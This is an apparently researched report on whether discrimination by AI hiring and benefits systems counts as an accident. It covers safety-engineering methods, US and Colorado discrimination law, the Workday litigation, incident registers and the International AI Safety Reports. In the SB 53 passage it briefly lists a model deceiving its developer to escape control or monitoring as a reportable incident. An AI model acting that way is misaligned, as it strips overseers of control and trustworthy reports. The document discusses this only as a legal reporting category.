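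FMEA lists the ways in which each part or step could fail and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives its priority. One participant's example of a failure was a chatbot that responds unfavourably to people from poorer postcodes. If the scores were 8, 5 and 9, its priority would be 360 out of a possible 1,000. (In Rismani and colleagues' summary, the last score rises as detection becomes more likely, which would give priority to the failures that are easiest to catch. The usual scale runs the other way.)

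The participants agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They found that FMEA helps little with thinking about how people and software interact. STPA appealed to many of them because it starts with stakeholders and losses, but some worried that a diagram of commands and feedback would misrepresent social relations. Another advantage of STPA is that it doesn't require a probability for each harm. One researcher said of some ethical concerns that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". With that much uncertainty, the numbers in an FMEA would be mostly guesswork.

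They also doubted that their companies would adopt either method. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants described teams that assessed a system but had no power to act on what they found, and product teams that were rewarded for launches. The missing authority in the example of the invented employer is therefore a realistic problem.

Rismani and colleagues present the study as exploratory. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, most came from large companies, and they were reacting to a short explanation. Their opinions are decent evidence about obstacles to adoption, which they knew firsthand, but weak evidence that STPA would reduce discrimination. Rismani and colleagues also cite an eight-participant study in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support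 machine learning.

Later research addresses fairness more directly. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) is a multiple-case study of organisations where bias is a particular concern. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) combines STPA with public registers of algorithms, and one of its examples of a loss is a municipality wrongly denying someone welfare benefits. Because STPA is complex, the researchers asked participants only to map the control structure, then used the results in their own full analysis. This division of labour seems sensible, since people who work with a system may know that a line of authority is missing when an outside engineer would not.

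The expense of STPA is a more serious obstacle for hiring software than for aircraft. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), STPA takes a lot of expert labour, developers often lack the expertise, and it is mainly used to prevent severe losses such as deaths. A single unfair rejection will rarely seem severe enough to justify the expense, even if thousands together would.

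### Who decides what counts as a loss?

STPA works the same way whether the loss is a crashed aircraft or a leaked password, so an employer can't learn from the method that discrimination matters. According to Leveson, the customer generally defines what counts as an accident, and occasionally the government does. A company free to build whatever it likes will consider its liability and the cost of accidents. The customer for a hiring tool is the employer, not the applicants. If US courts narrowed disparate impact doctrine, employers would have less reason to list unintended disparities as losses.

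The project that listed microbes on a distant moon shows that analysts can protect parties who will never take part in their discussions. But someone has to represent those parties' interests, whether they are microbes or applicants.

The wording of the loss matters too. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on AI ethics assurance, gives "loss of fairness" as an example, which is too vague to settle which cases count. "Because of a protected trait" is clearer, but it may not cover a minimum grade that excludes far more people of one race without a good reason. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica and Northpointe would have listed different losses. Analysts could list both and rank them, as Leveson recommends when goals conflict, but the ranking would be the same political choice that divided the two sides. Rismani and colleagues similarly argue that hazard analysis might make software that classifies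 people by gender slightly safer, but couldn't resolve the objection that nobody should automate the task.

The breadth of Leveson's definition also makes it less informative to say that discrimination can be an accident. The handbook's examples of losses include damage to a company's reputation and to customer satisfaction, so an unpopular advert could also count as an accident.

### Does an accident have to be a single event?

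Leveson calls an accident an event, but some official definitions are narrower. Fraunhofer's *Accident*, a wiki page that collects such definitions, quotes a European railway directive under which an accident is a "sudden event" or a specific chain of such events. Discrimination by a hiring tool often doesn't fit either description. If a tool passes 400 of 1,000 qualified men and 250 of 1,000 equally qualified women, 150 more women would have passed at the men's rate. It may be impossible to tell which of the 750 rejected women those are, and so to identify any particular rejection as the accident.

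The objection holds against the railway definition but not against Leveson's. She counts pollution, which often builds up gradually, as a loss. Her book also analyses Vioxx, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks. Doctors usually couldn't tell whether the drug had caused a particular patient's heart attack, but it did cause additional heart attacks among patients as a whole. The 150 missing women are the same kind of loss.

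In practice, though, a train derailment prompts an investigation, while an unfair rejection can go unnoticed because it looks like any other rejection. An organisation that waits for an obvious accident before investigating may never start, which is why the weekly pass rates are important in the hiring example.

### Harms that an organisation chose

Leveson defines an accident as "undesired or unplanned" in the main text of her book, but as "undesired and unplanned" in the appendix.

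With "or", a harm that an organisation planned can be an accident if some stakeholders didn't want it. University discounts meant to attract richer applicants would count, because poorer applicants don't want to lose the money, but so would a burglary, because the householder didn't want it. "And" is more plausible, and her 1995 definition uses it. On that reading, a planned harm is not an accident, however many people object to it.

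Her definition is still wider than the 2016 one, because people can expect a harm without planning it, as the employer does when it releases an unfair tool rather than take a month to fix it.

In the Dutch case, the benefits office planned the extra checks on non-citizens, so they were not an accident under either definition. It also planned to reclaim money from families with incomplete paperwork. It probably did not plan for those families to lose their homes, so that part of the harm could be an accident in Leveson's sense.

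STPA can be used on planned harms as well. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave words such as "unintended" and "accidental" out of their descriptions of hazards, and they treat sabotage as another kind of scenario. A regulator could therefore analyse a hiring tool without first establishing what the employer wanted. An employer that benefits from a disparity in hiring is unlikely to commission the analysis itself, so the regulator would need a legal right to find out who controls the tool and what they know.

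## What does calling discrimination an accident do to responsibility for it?

Lawyers disagreed about whether discrimination could be an accident long before employers used software to rank applicants. They argued about managers who are biased without knowing it, and about whether an employer should be liable for harm nobody intended. Many arguments about algorithms now repeat parts of that dispute.

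### Wax and Selmi on unconscious bias

In *Discrimination as Accident* (1999), law professor Amy Wax considers a supervisor who believes he applies one standard to everyone but minds spelling mistakes more when a Hispanic clerk makes them. Wax agrees that he treats the clerk worse because of ethnicity, that this is a kind of disparate treatment, and that such treatment does harm.

She calls this bias a workplace accident because it is inadvertent and unpredictable, and because it injures people as a side effect of something useful, namely employing them in a business. She can then ask what accident lawyers ask about any injury, which is what making someone pay for it would achieve. Her case against liability goes roughly as follows:

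1. Liability reduces a harm only if the people who have to pay can do something about it at a sensible cost.
2. Employers know of no precaution that reliably removes unconscious bias from the subjective judgements that managers have to make.
3. Liability will therefore prevent little of this bias.
4. Employers will still spend money on avoiding lawsuits. They may set up diversity programmes or discipline fewer people from protected groups, whether or not this makes anyone's judgement fairer, and they may introduce new bias.
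5. Courts will often compensate the wrong people, because unconscious bias comes and goes and only sometimes changes a decision.

Wax suggests that employees may be better able than employers to reduce biased assessments. She concludes that the law should address unconscious bias by means other than lawsuits modelled on Title VII, or leave it to pressures outside the law.

Michael Selmi's reply in the same journal, *Discrimination as Accident: Old Whine, New Bottle*, mainly attacks the claim that no precaution works. A supervisor can be unaware of a bias that other people could easily control. Someone could show him the pattern in his marking, a second person could review it, or the firm could adopt more objective criteria. Selmi compares him to a driver who didn't know she was doing 80 miles an hour. People would tell her to look at the speedometer, because she could still control her speed.

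He also foresees trouble with proof if unconscious bias carried no liability. Suppose a hiring manager votes against 95 per cent of the women, supports about half of the men, and says he never noticed the difference. Every employer would have a reason to plead ignorance, and the rejected women would have to prove that the manager's bias was conscious.

Selmi comments on the word "accident" in a footnote. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless driving, people regularly pay for accidents. Employers pay for workplace accidents through compensation schemes, and children don't escape punishment just by saying they broke something by accident. Calling a harm an accident means that the person responsible didn't intend it or would have preferred it not to happen. It doesn't imply that nobody could have prevented it.

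Selmi is right about the word "accident", but Wax's argument doesn't depend on it. She borrows from accident law, which is largely about when people must pay for harm they didn't intend, and she objects to liability because she thinks it wouldn't work. Selmi notes that she leaves existing liability in place in the end, which he thinks contradicts her preceding hundred or so pages. He assumes too much about control in his speedometer example, because a supervisor in 1999 had no comparable instrument for measuring how much of a low mark came from the employee's race. A second reviewer might help, or might have the same bias.

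### Testing software instead of a mind

Software comes closer to providing the instrument Selmi needed. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A court can ask a manager why he rejected someone, but he may lie or not know. People who build a screening tool must choose which outcome to predict, which inputs to allow and whose records to use for training. If they keep a record of those choices, an expert can examine each one and measure its effect on different groups. The expert can also submit an application twice with one detail changed and compare the results.

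Karvonen and Marks did the last of these by changing the names on résumés. Nobody could do the same with a manager, who would remember the first copy. Testing can also lead to a repair, as it did with the hospital algorithm, where the company and the researchers removed most of the measured bias by changing the label. Wax's premise that no reliable precaution exists is therefore much less plausible for software than for supervisors, which weakens her conclusion about deterrence when it is applied to software.

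Her worry about compensation is also weaker. If a tool wrongly rejects some women in a pool of 750, statistics alone can't identify them. But if the employer has kept the applications, it can correct the tool, score everyone again and see who passes. The result depends on how the tool is corrected, so it isn't perfect proof of who lost a job, but it is better evidence than a court would have about a supervisor's mood on the day he marked a memo.

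Her prediction that employers will spend money to reduce their legal risk without reducing bias holds up best. An employer could buy an audit that compares pass rates but doesn't test whether the tool can identify good workers, as in Narayanan's example of the video interviews.

Applicants also can rarely run the tests. A rejected applicant typically gets an automatic email and cannot find out her score. Even the employer may see only the scores, because the vendor keeps the model and the training data secret. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues know this, and are optimistic only if the law requires companies to keep such records and open them to examination.

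According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to stop requiring employers to keep data for analysing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Together with a plan to end another reporting duty, this could remove the main federal requirement to collect demographic data on applicants. Without those data, even an expert with full access to a hiring tool might be unable to determine the race, sex or ethnicity of the applicants it had rejected.

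### When good intentions are no defence

Disparate impact doctrine makes most of the argument about accidents irrelevant. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court accepted that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate, and cited as a sign of good intentions that it paid two thirds of the cost of high school courses for employees who lacked the schooling it required. The company lost anyway because it couldn't show that its tests and diploma requirement were related to ability to do the jobs.

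An employer with a biased hiring tool could not defend itself by proving that the bias was an accident in the 2016 sense. It would have to justify the tool itself, which Duke Power failed to do with its tests.

Intent still affects how much an employer pays, so calling discrimination an accident has served in American courts as an argument for paying less. Since 1991, federal law has allowed compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII only for intentional discrimination. Someone who wins a disparate impact claim can get back pay and a court order, but no damages for distress or to punish the employer. Selmi cites a similar distinction in age discrimination law, where a federal appeals court held in 1989 that proof of "subtle and unconscious" bias did not show wilful discrimination, which carries a heavier penalty.

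### Federal policy since April 2025

The Trump administration wants intent to matter much more. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The opinion also treats common selection procedures, including aptitude tests, as presumptively job-related, according to the National Law Review's article on the guidelines. Plaintiffs would have to prove causation and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Duke Power used aptitude tests, which would have been presumed job-related under this approach.

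On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agency expected to finish in November and for the rule to take effect in January 2027. Those parts probably include the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the comparison group's. The hiring tool that passes 40 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women has a ratio of 62.5 per cent, well below that threshold.

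The EEOC has also largely stopped pursuing disparate impact complaints itself. On October 28, it voted two to one to rescind guidance on criminal records. The National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* predicted that the agency would continue to issue letters allowing people who complain of disparate impact to sue for themselves. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the Office's opinion doesn't change the statute, and withdrawing guidelines doesn't either, so these suits remain possible. But private plaintiffs have to find a lawyer and obtain evidence without the agency's help, and evidence about software is expensive.

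The Justice Department mainly objects that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability for unequal results. Wax made a similar prediction about employers in 1999. The pressure can be real. An employer worried about a lawsuit might quietly set a lower threshold for one group, and the people who lost places because of it could complain of disparate treatment.

An employer with a biased algorithm often has another option, though. The repair of the hospital algorithm used a better label for everyone and did not add race to the inputs, although detecting the problem and checking the repair required data on patients' race. If courts treated even using race data for these checks as suspect, employers would find it harder to reduce a disparity lawfully, and the crude adjustments that the Department dislikes would be among the few methods left.

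### Negligence as a middle course

Negligence law holds people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It requires no bad intent, but unlike disparate impact law, it excuses a defendant who was careful enough. Being surprised by the harm is a defense only if a careful person would also have been surprised. This standard seems to fit the case of a company that sells speech recognition software without testing it on different dialects.

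David Benjamin Oppenheimer argued in *Negligent Discrimination* (1993) that employers should be liable when they fail to prevent discrimination that they know about or should expect. In *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), Andrés Páez applies the idea to discrimination by hiring software, which he thinks neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact doctrine handles well.

Ifeoma Ajunwa goes further in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), proposing that if an employer fails to audit its hiring software for disparate impact and correct any it finds, a court could treat the failure as prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless the employer rebuts it. She calls this "discrimination per se", after negligence per se, the tort rule that breaking a safety statute counts as negligence.

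Failing to audit is doubtful evidence that an employer intends to discriminate, since most employers who don't audit are probably ignorant or unwilling to spend the money. Ajunwa's rule makes more sense as a rule of proof, because it would make not testing riskier than testing. At present an employer may prefer not to test, because a test that finds a disparity shows that the employer knew about it, and not knowing makes the harm look more like an accident.

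Andrew Selbst explains why negligence fits AI poorly in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). He focuses mainly on people, such as doctors, who use AI to help them make decisions. Under negligence law, they should foresee errors and guard against them. But they often use a tool because it finds patterns they can't see, so they may be unable to tell when it is wrong. They may also lack the time or attention to check it.

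Selbst also worries about how such tools distribute mistakes. Suppose a person is wrong in 10 per cent of cases in each group. The invented system, which is wrong in 5 per cent of majority cases and 35 per cent of minority cases, is wrong in 8 per cent overall. A hospital that switched to it could say it had reasonably chosen the more accurate option, although the minority would be far worse off.

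Engineers who build a system can't predict which person it will misjudge, but they can measure its error rate for each group before their company sells it. A negligence claim therefore seems stronger against a developer who never tested the system than against a recruiter who trusted its score.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado wrote something close to negligence into statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact from the use of an AI system, so it covered both intended and unintended discrimination. It required developers, and the companies that used their systems, to take "reasonable care" against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of it. A developer that discovered its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell its known customers and the state's attorney general.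 A company that followed the rules would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care.

Under this law, a company could not have escaped responsibility merely by failing to look for discrimination, but under the 2016 definition, a harm more easily counts as an accident if the company did not know about it.

The law never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it from February to June 2026. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) describes how it was then challenged and replaced within weeks. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would force it to make its Grok model express Colorado's view of fairness. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that a duty to prevent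 unequal outcomes forces companies to make decisions based on race and sex. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement with the state's agreement, and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement law.

The Department's argument had some basis in the law's text, because the definition exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The argument was weaker against the duty of care, which a company could often have met by testing its system and choosing a better label or more representative data. The legislature replaced the law before the courts settled the matter.

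The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It focuses on telling people that a company has used automated technology, as the table shows.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Flaws that a developer must disclose to customers | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
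| What a rejected applicant may get | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description of the tool's role, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |

The seemingly small change in what developers must disclose could matter a good deal. A developer that has never tested its product by race may know of no relevant flaw and so have nothing to disclose. Applicants can't make up for this because their right to correct data doesn't cover predictions or scores, and companies can withhold trade secrets.

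Colorado's new AI law deals better with who should pay. As the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes, it voids contract terms that protect developers or their customers from liability for their own discrimination. In a lawsuit under Colorado's existing discrimination law, fault must be divided according to each party's contribution. If a vendor trains a biased model and an employer makes the bias worse by raising the threshold, both can be liable. But the vendor isn't liable if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor didn't intend, market or agree to.

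Under Colorado law, using automated technology "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" liability for discrimination, so an employer there can't defend itself by blaming the software.

### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

British and European law has a different way to hold people responsible for discrimination they didn't intend. Direct discrimination roughly corresponds to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination to disparate impact. An employer can try to justify indirect discrimination, but generally can't justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age. Most writers have assumed that algorithmic bias is indirect. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some of it is direct, because direct discrimination doesn't require a bad motive.

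An English case about a swimming pool shows that direct discrimination does not require a hostile motive. Eastleigh council let people of pensionable age swim free, and at the time women reached that age at 60 and men at 65. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The council meant to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but in 1990 the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

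An algorithm can use a criterion of the same kind without anyone choosing it. Amazon's experimental tool marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain", which hardly any man would have on his résumé. If that counts as direct discrimination, a British employer couldn't defend such a tool by showing that it predicted performance well or that the result surprised its engineers. The Dutch benefits model, which gave points for not being a citizen, would be an even clearer case in the UK, where race legally includes nationality.

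The approach is harder to apply when a model combines hundreds of weak clues, none of which matches sex or race exactly. A court would then have to decide whether the combination matched the protected trait so closely that the model was in effect using that trait.

American law may be closer to this than it seems. Selmi argues that even intentional discrimination in US law requires only a deliberate act that treats people differently, not hostility or a wish to harm. Wax counts unconscious bias as disparate treatment because the worker's race or sex causes the worse judgement. By her definition, a language model that changes its recommendation when only the name on a résumé changes does much the same thing as the supervisor with the memo. It is uncertain whether an American court would accept this about software.

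### A programmed rule and a learned ranking

Two American lawsuits about hiring software show that responsibility for discrimination depends heavily on how the software came to reject people. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant reportedly discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

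A rule of that kind needs no machine learning, though journalists often called this a case of AI discrimination. If the EEOC's account is right, the software did what someone had programmed it to do. That would be disparate treatment based on age, which no plausible definition would count as an accident.

*Mobley v. Workday* is much less clear. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday, the vendor, in February 2023. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that he began to suspect a machine when a rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend. The timing suggests automation, but it doesn't show that an AI system made the decision, since software can send rejections that a person decided on earlier.

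Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024 on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, which left the case centred on disparate impact. In June 2026 she rejected most of another attempt by Workday to end the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the surviving claims include one about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which may disadvantage disabled people.

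The June ruling also let people who live and applied for work outside California sue under that state's discrimination law. They allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. This could matter if federal courts adopt the Justice Department's narrow view of disparate impact, although the Department might raise its constitutional objection against state laws too, as it did in Colorado.

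Workday denies the allegations and says its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. That would be a good answer to a claim like the EEOC's against iTutorGroup, but it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report by a small news site on the two filings, sets out its main arguments:

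- Workday is a software vendor, and recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.
- The challenged features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.
- More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but for most of them there is no evidence that the software scored them at all.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over contain no ages.
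- Applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

Workday doesn't call the harm an accident in any of these arguments, and it would gain little by doing so now that the claims of intentional discrimination are gone. The parties disagree about who made the decisions and whether the software affected them.

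The comparison between employers shows little as described, because most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers, with or without AI. A useful comparison would measure how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications got each result, and how much those rates changed when a feature was on. This requires knowing the applicants' ages. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues may be right that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, but more than three years into this case the applicants still lack a basic piece of the evidence.

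Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins both, Mobley could still pursue his own claims. But he would need statistics about thousands of other applicants to prove a disparate impact, and few people could afford to obtain those statistics for the sake of one job.

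## How do incident registers, regulators and safety researchers classify discrimination?

People who keep public registers of AI failures have an easier job than courts, which must decide who should pay for discrimination. Register keepers only decide whether a case belongs on the list, and they can usually do that without knowing what anyone intended. Legislators and safety researchers disagree more about how to classify discrimination.

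Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions now in use. The table gives the main ones.

| Who uses the term | Term | What it covers | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public register | Incident | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | No, near misses count |
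| AIAAIC, another public register | Incident | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | No |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Incident | Injury; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes |
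| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Four kinds of event involving the most advanced models, such as the theft of a model that leads to someone's death | Not always |

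None of these definitions depends on whether a designer wanted or expected the harm. Discrimination can meet any of them except California's.

### What the registers record

The AI Incident Database, launched around 2020, has the loosest definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes its editors' guide, which requires only "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Of the four conditions for an accident in the 2016 sense, the guide keeps only harm, which need not be proven or have occurred. The rule that iTutorGroup allegedly wrote to reject older applicants would qualify, even though it was not an accident. So would the hospital algorithm that predicted spending. Workday's software would also qualify, even though the company denies the claims in court, because an allegation is enough.

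Harm that nobody has noticed yet is harder to classify. McGregor (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a separate category called an AI "issue" for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The database then held more than 300 incidents, and its editors had a backlog of cases that didn't meet their criteria. Discrimination by the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested only in simulated hiring would count as an issue.

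Discrimination can be hard to classify as either an issue or an incident. McGregor discusses a system affecting Palestinians that editors could record as an issue, meaning a risk of future harm, or as an incident, if they decide that its existence alone already affects people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination. Editors who consistently took the second view would record many discriminatory systems as incidents before those systems had made any decisions.

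The OECD adopted its definition of an AI incident in 2024 and kept it in 2025 for a common reporting framework, which it intends as a global benchmark. The definition covers discrimination as a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes a different OECD wording that names "non-discrimination". The 2024 definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. Because it lists "use" separately from "malfunction", an incident can occur when the system works correctly, including when an official deliberately uses it to discriminate.

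Unlike the railway definition of an accident, the OECD's definition of an incident doesn't require anything sudden. It includes "an event, circumstance or series of events", and a hiring tool that passes too few women for three years is at least a circumstance. AIAAIC's definition fits this case poorly because it requires a sudden event that becomes public. The tool might not count until a journalist or a lawsuit exposed it, and even then the sudden event would be the exposure.

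The founders of the AI Incident Database probably took the word "incident" from the registers they used as models, rather than from any argument against "accident". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) traces the database's inspiration to the CVE program, a public catalogue of software security flaws, and to other incident reporting. McGregor also compares it with aviation databases. The word is practical because it covers near misses and can be used without taking a view about intention. The editors use "accidents" for self-driving car crashes and list algorithmic discrimination beside them as another kind of incident. As late as 2024, though, the OECD called "AI incident" an "emerging term".

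### Recording intention separately from harm

A register can still record intention when the definition leaves it out. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies each risk it catalogues by the entity that causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and timing. This scheme derives from a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy. A separate scheme sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies both schemes to real incidents.

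Recording the type of harm separately from intent seems better than keeping a single list of accidents. An editor can classify an incident as discrimination and then mark it as intended or unintended, so a discovery about what the designers knew changes only the second label. With a single list, editors might have added the Dutch benefits model in 2013 and removed it when investigators read the scorecard.

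The AI Incident Database also offers several schemes, because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. One, from CSET, classifies the harm and includes violations of human rights as a category. Another classifies the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, which editors can mark as "known" or "potential". But in 2024 only 214 incidents had a classification under CSET's scheme and 188 under the technical one, and Sidhu and colleagues report that editors have not applied any scheme to the whole database. The database therefore can't show what share of recorded discrimination came from a technical fault.

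Counts of incidents are even less reliable. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether harm from one model to many people is one incident or many is an open problem. If 150 women miss out on an interview because of a biased hiring tool and the editors make one entry, while every crash of a self-driving car gets its own, discrimination will look rare. Evidence of discrimination also often comes in articles explaining a pattern. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cautions that the registers contain reports like these, which aren't discrete incidents.

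Undercounting is probably the larger problem. The OECD's monitor finds cases in the news, and the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public. Both depend on someone noticing the harm. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Unfair rejections are far harder for applicants to notice than outages are for customers.

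### When a developer has to tell the authorities

A statute needs a more precise definition of an incident than a register does, because the statute's definition determines who has to report what. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". These breaches can include discrimination, since EU law prohibits several kinds of it. Article 73 allows two days to notify the authorities of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else, including discrimination.

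Harm to health or property must be serious to count, but the clause on fundamental rights has no such threshold. Read literally, it makes the unlawful rejection of a single applicant a serious incident. That seems surprisingly strict for a harm that many people regard as less urgent than a crash.

The clause may be much weaker in practice, because the developer first has to recognise that someone has broken the law. Employers can sometimes justify indirect discrimination, so a vendor that believes its tool is justified will see nothing to report, and a court may take years to decide otherwise. A vendor that has never tested its tool for differences by sex or race may also have nothing to report, as with Colorado's duty to disclose known flaws.

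California drew the line elsewhere. Under SB 53, a developer of frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones, must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
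- a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. A developer must therefore report some deceptive behaviour that has hurt nobody, but these definitions don't require it to report that its model rejected thousands of applicants because of their names. Other laws in both states still prohibit discrimination. Legislators treated it as a legal problem separate from frontier safety, much as the 2016 agenda listed it separately from accidents.

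### Where the International AI Safety Reports put bias

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It listed "bias and underrepresentation" as a malfunction, alongside products that don't work and loss of control. Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by about 30 countries advise.

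The full report, published in January 2025 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), puts bias in the same place. The experts define bias as "systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews", often with unfair results. They define discrimination as unfair treatment based on attributes such as race, age or religion, and neither definition mentions intention.

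"Malfunction" is the closest of the three headings to "accident", but it suits some of the section's examples better than others. The experts' hypothetical model for expectant mothers in rural Malawi, trained on data from mothers in urban Canada, would be malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. But the experts also trace bias to existing social inequalities and to filters that companies use to align a system with a particular worldview. A filter that does what the company wants isn't malfunctioning. In the previous section, they define reliability as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function", and by that standard a tool can be reliable and still biased. The examples don't all fit under one heading, since the inequality could have gone under systemic risks and a deliberately discriminatory system under malicious use.

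The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) has no section on bias, and only reliability and loss of control remain under malfunctions. According to a footnote, the scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report also covered "bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The new edition focuses on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and is meant to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel.

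So the experts left bias to others, without deciding that it was no longer a malfunction. Their reason is sensible, because a summary of the evidence is most useful where the evidence is new and uncertain, but they applied it unevenly. The 2025 edition named six kinds of harm from general-purpose AI as already well established: scams, sexual images made without consent, images of child abuse, biased outputs, unreliable outputs and violations of privacy. The 2026 edition still covers scams, sexual images made without consent and unreliable outputs, and acknowledges that harms from AI-generated content are well documented. If being well established had been enough to exclude a harm, the 2026 edition would have left these out too.

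Bias also changes as models change. DSIT's edition reported that researchers had recently found subtler forms, such as models that respond differently depending on the user's dialect. This is a new finding about general-purpose models, much like the findings the 2026 edition was designed to collect.

### Does work on bias belong to AI safety even if bias isn't an accident?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think that the field should include work on bias. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. On this definition, a project to reduce discrimination qualifies whether the discrimination was an accident, a policy or something in between.

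They believe that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. As evidence that it is popular, they cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but they read the paper generously. It is about unintended harm from poor design, and both qualifications exclude cases that the new definition includes, such as a benefits office that knowingly gives people points for being foreign. They also cite CSET's definition, which is likewise about "unintended behavior", and the US AI Safety Institute's stated purpose, which referred to the risks of "advanced AI", a term that would not usually cover a scorecard.

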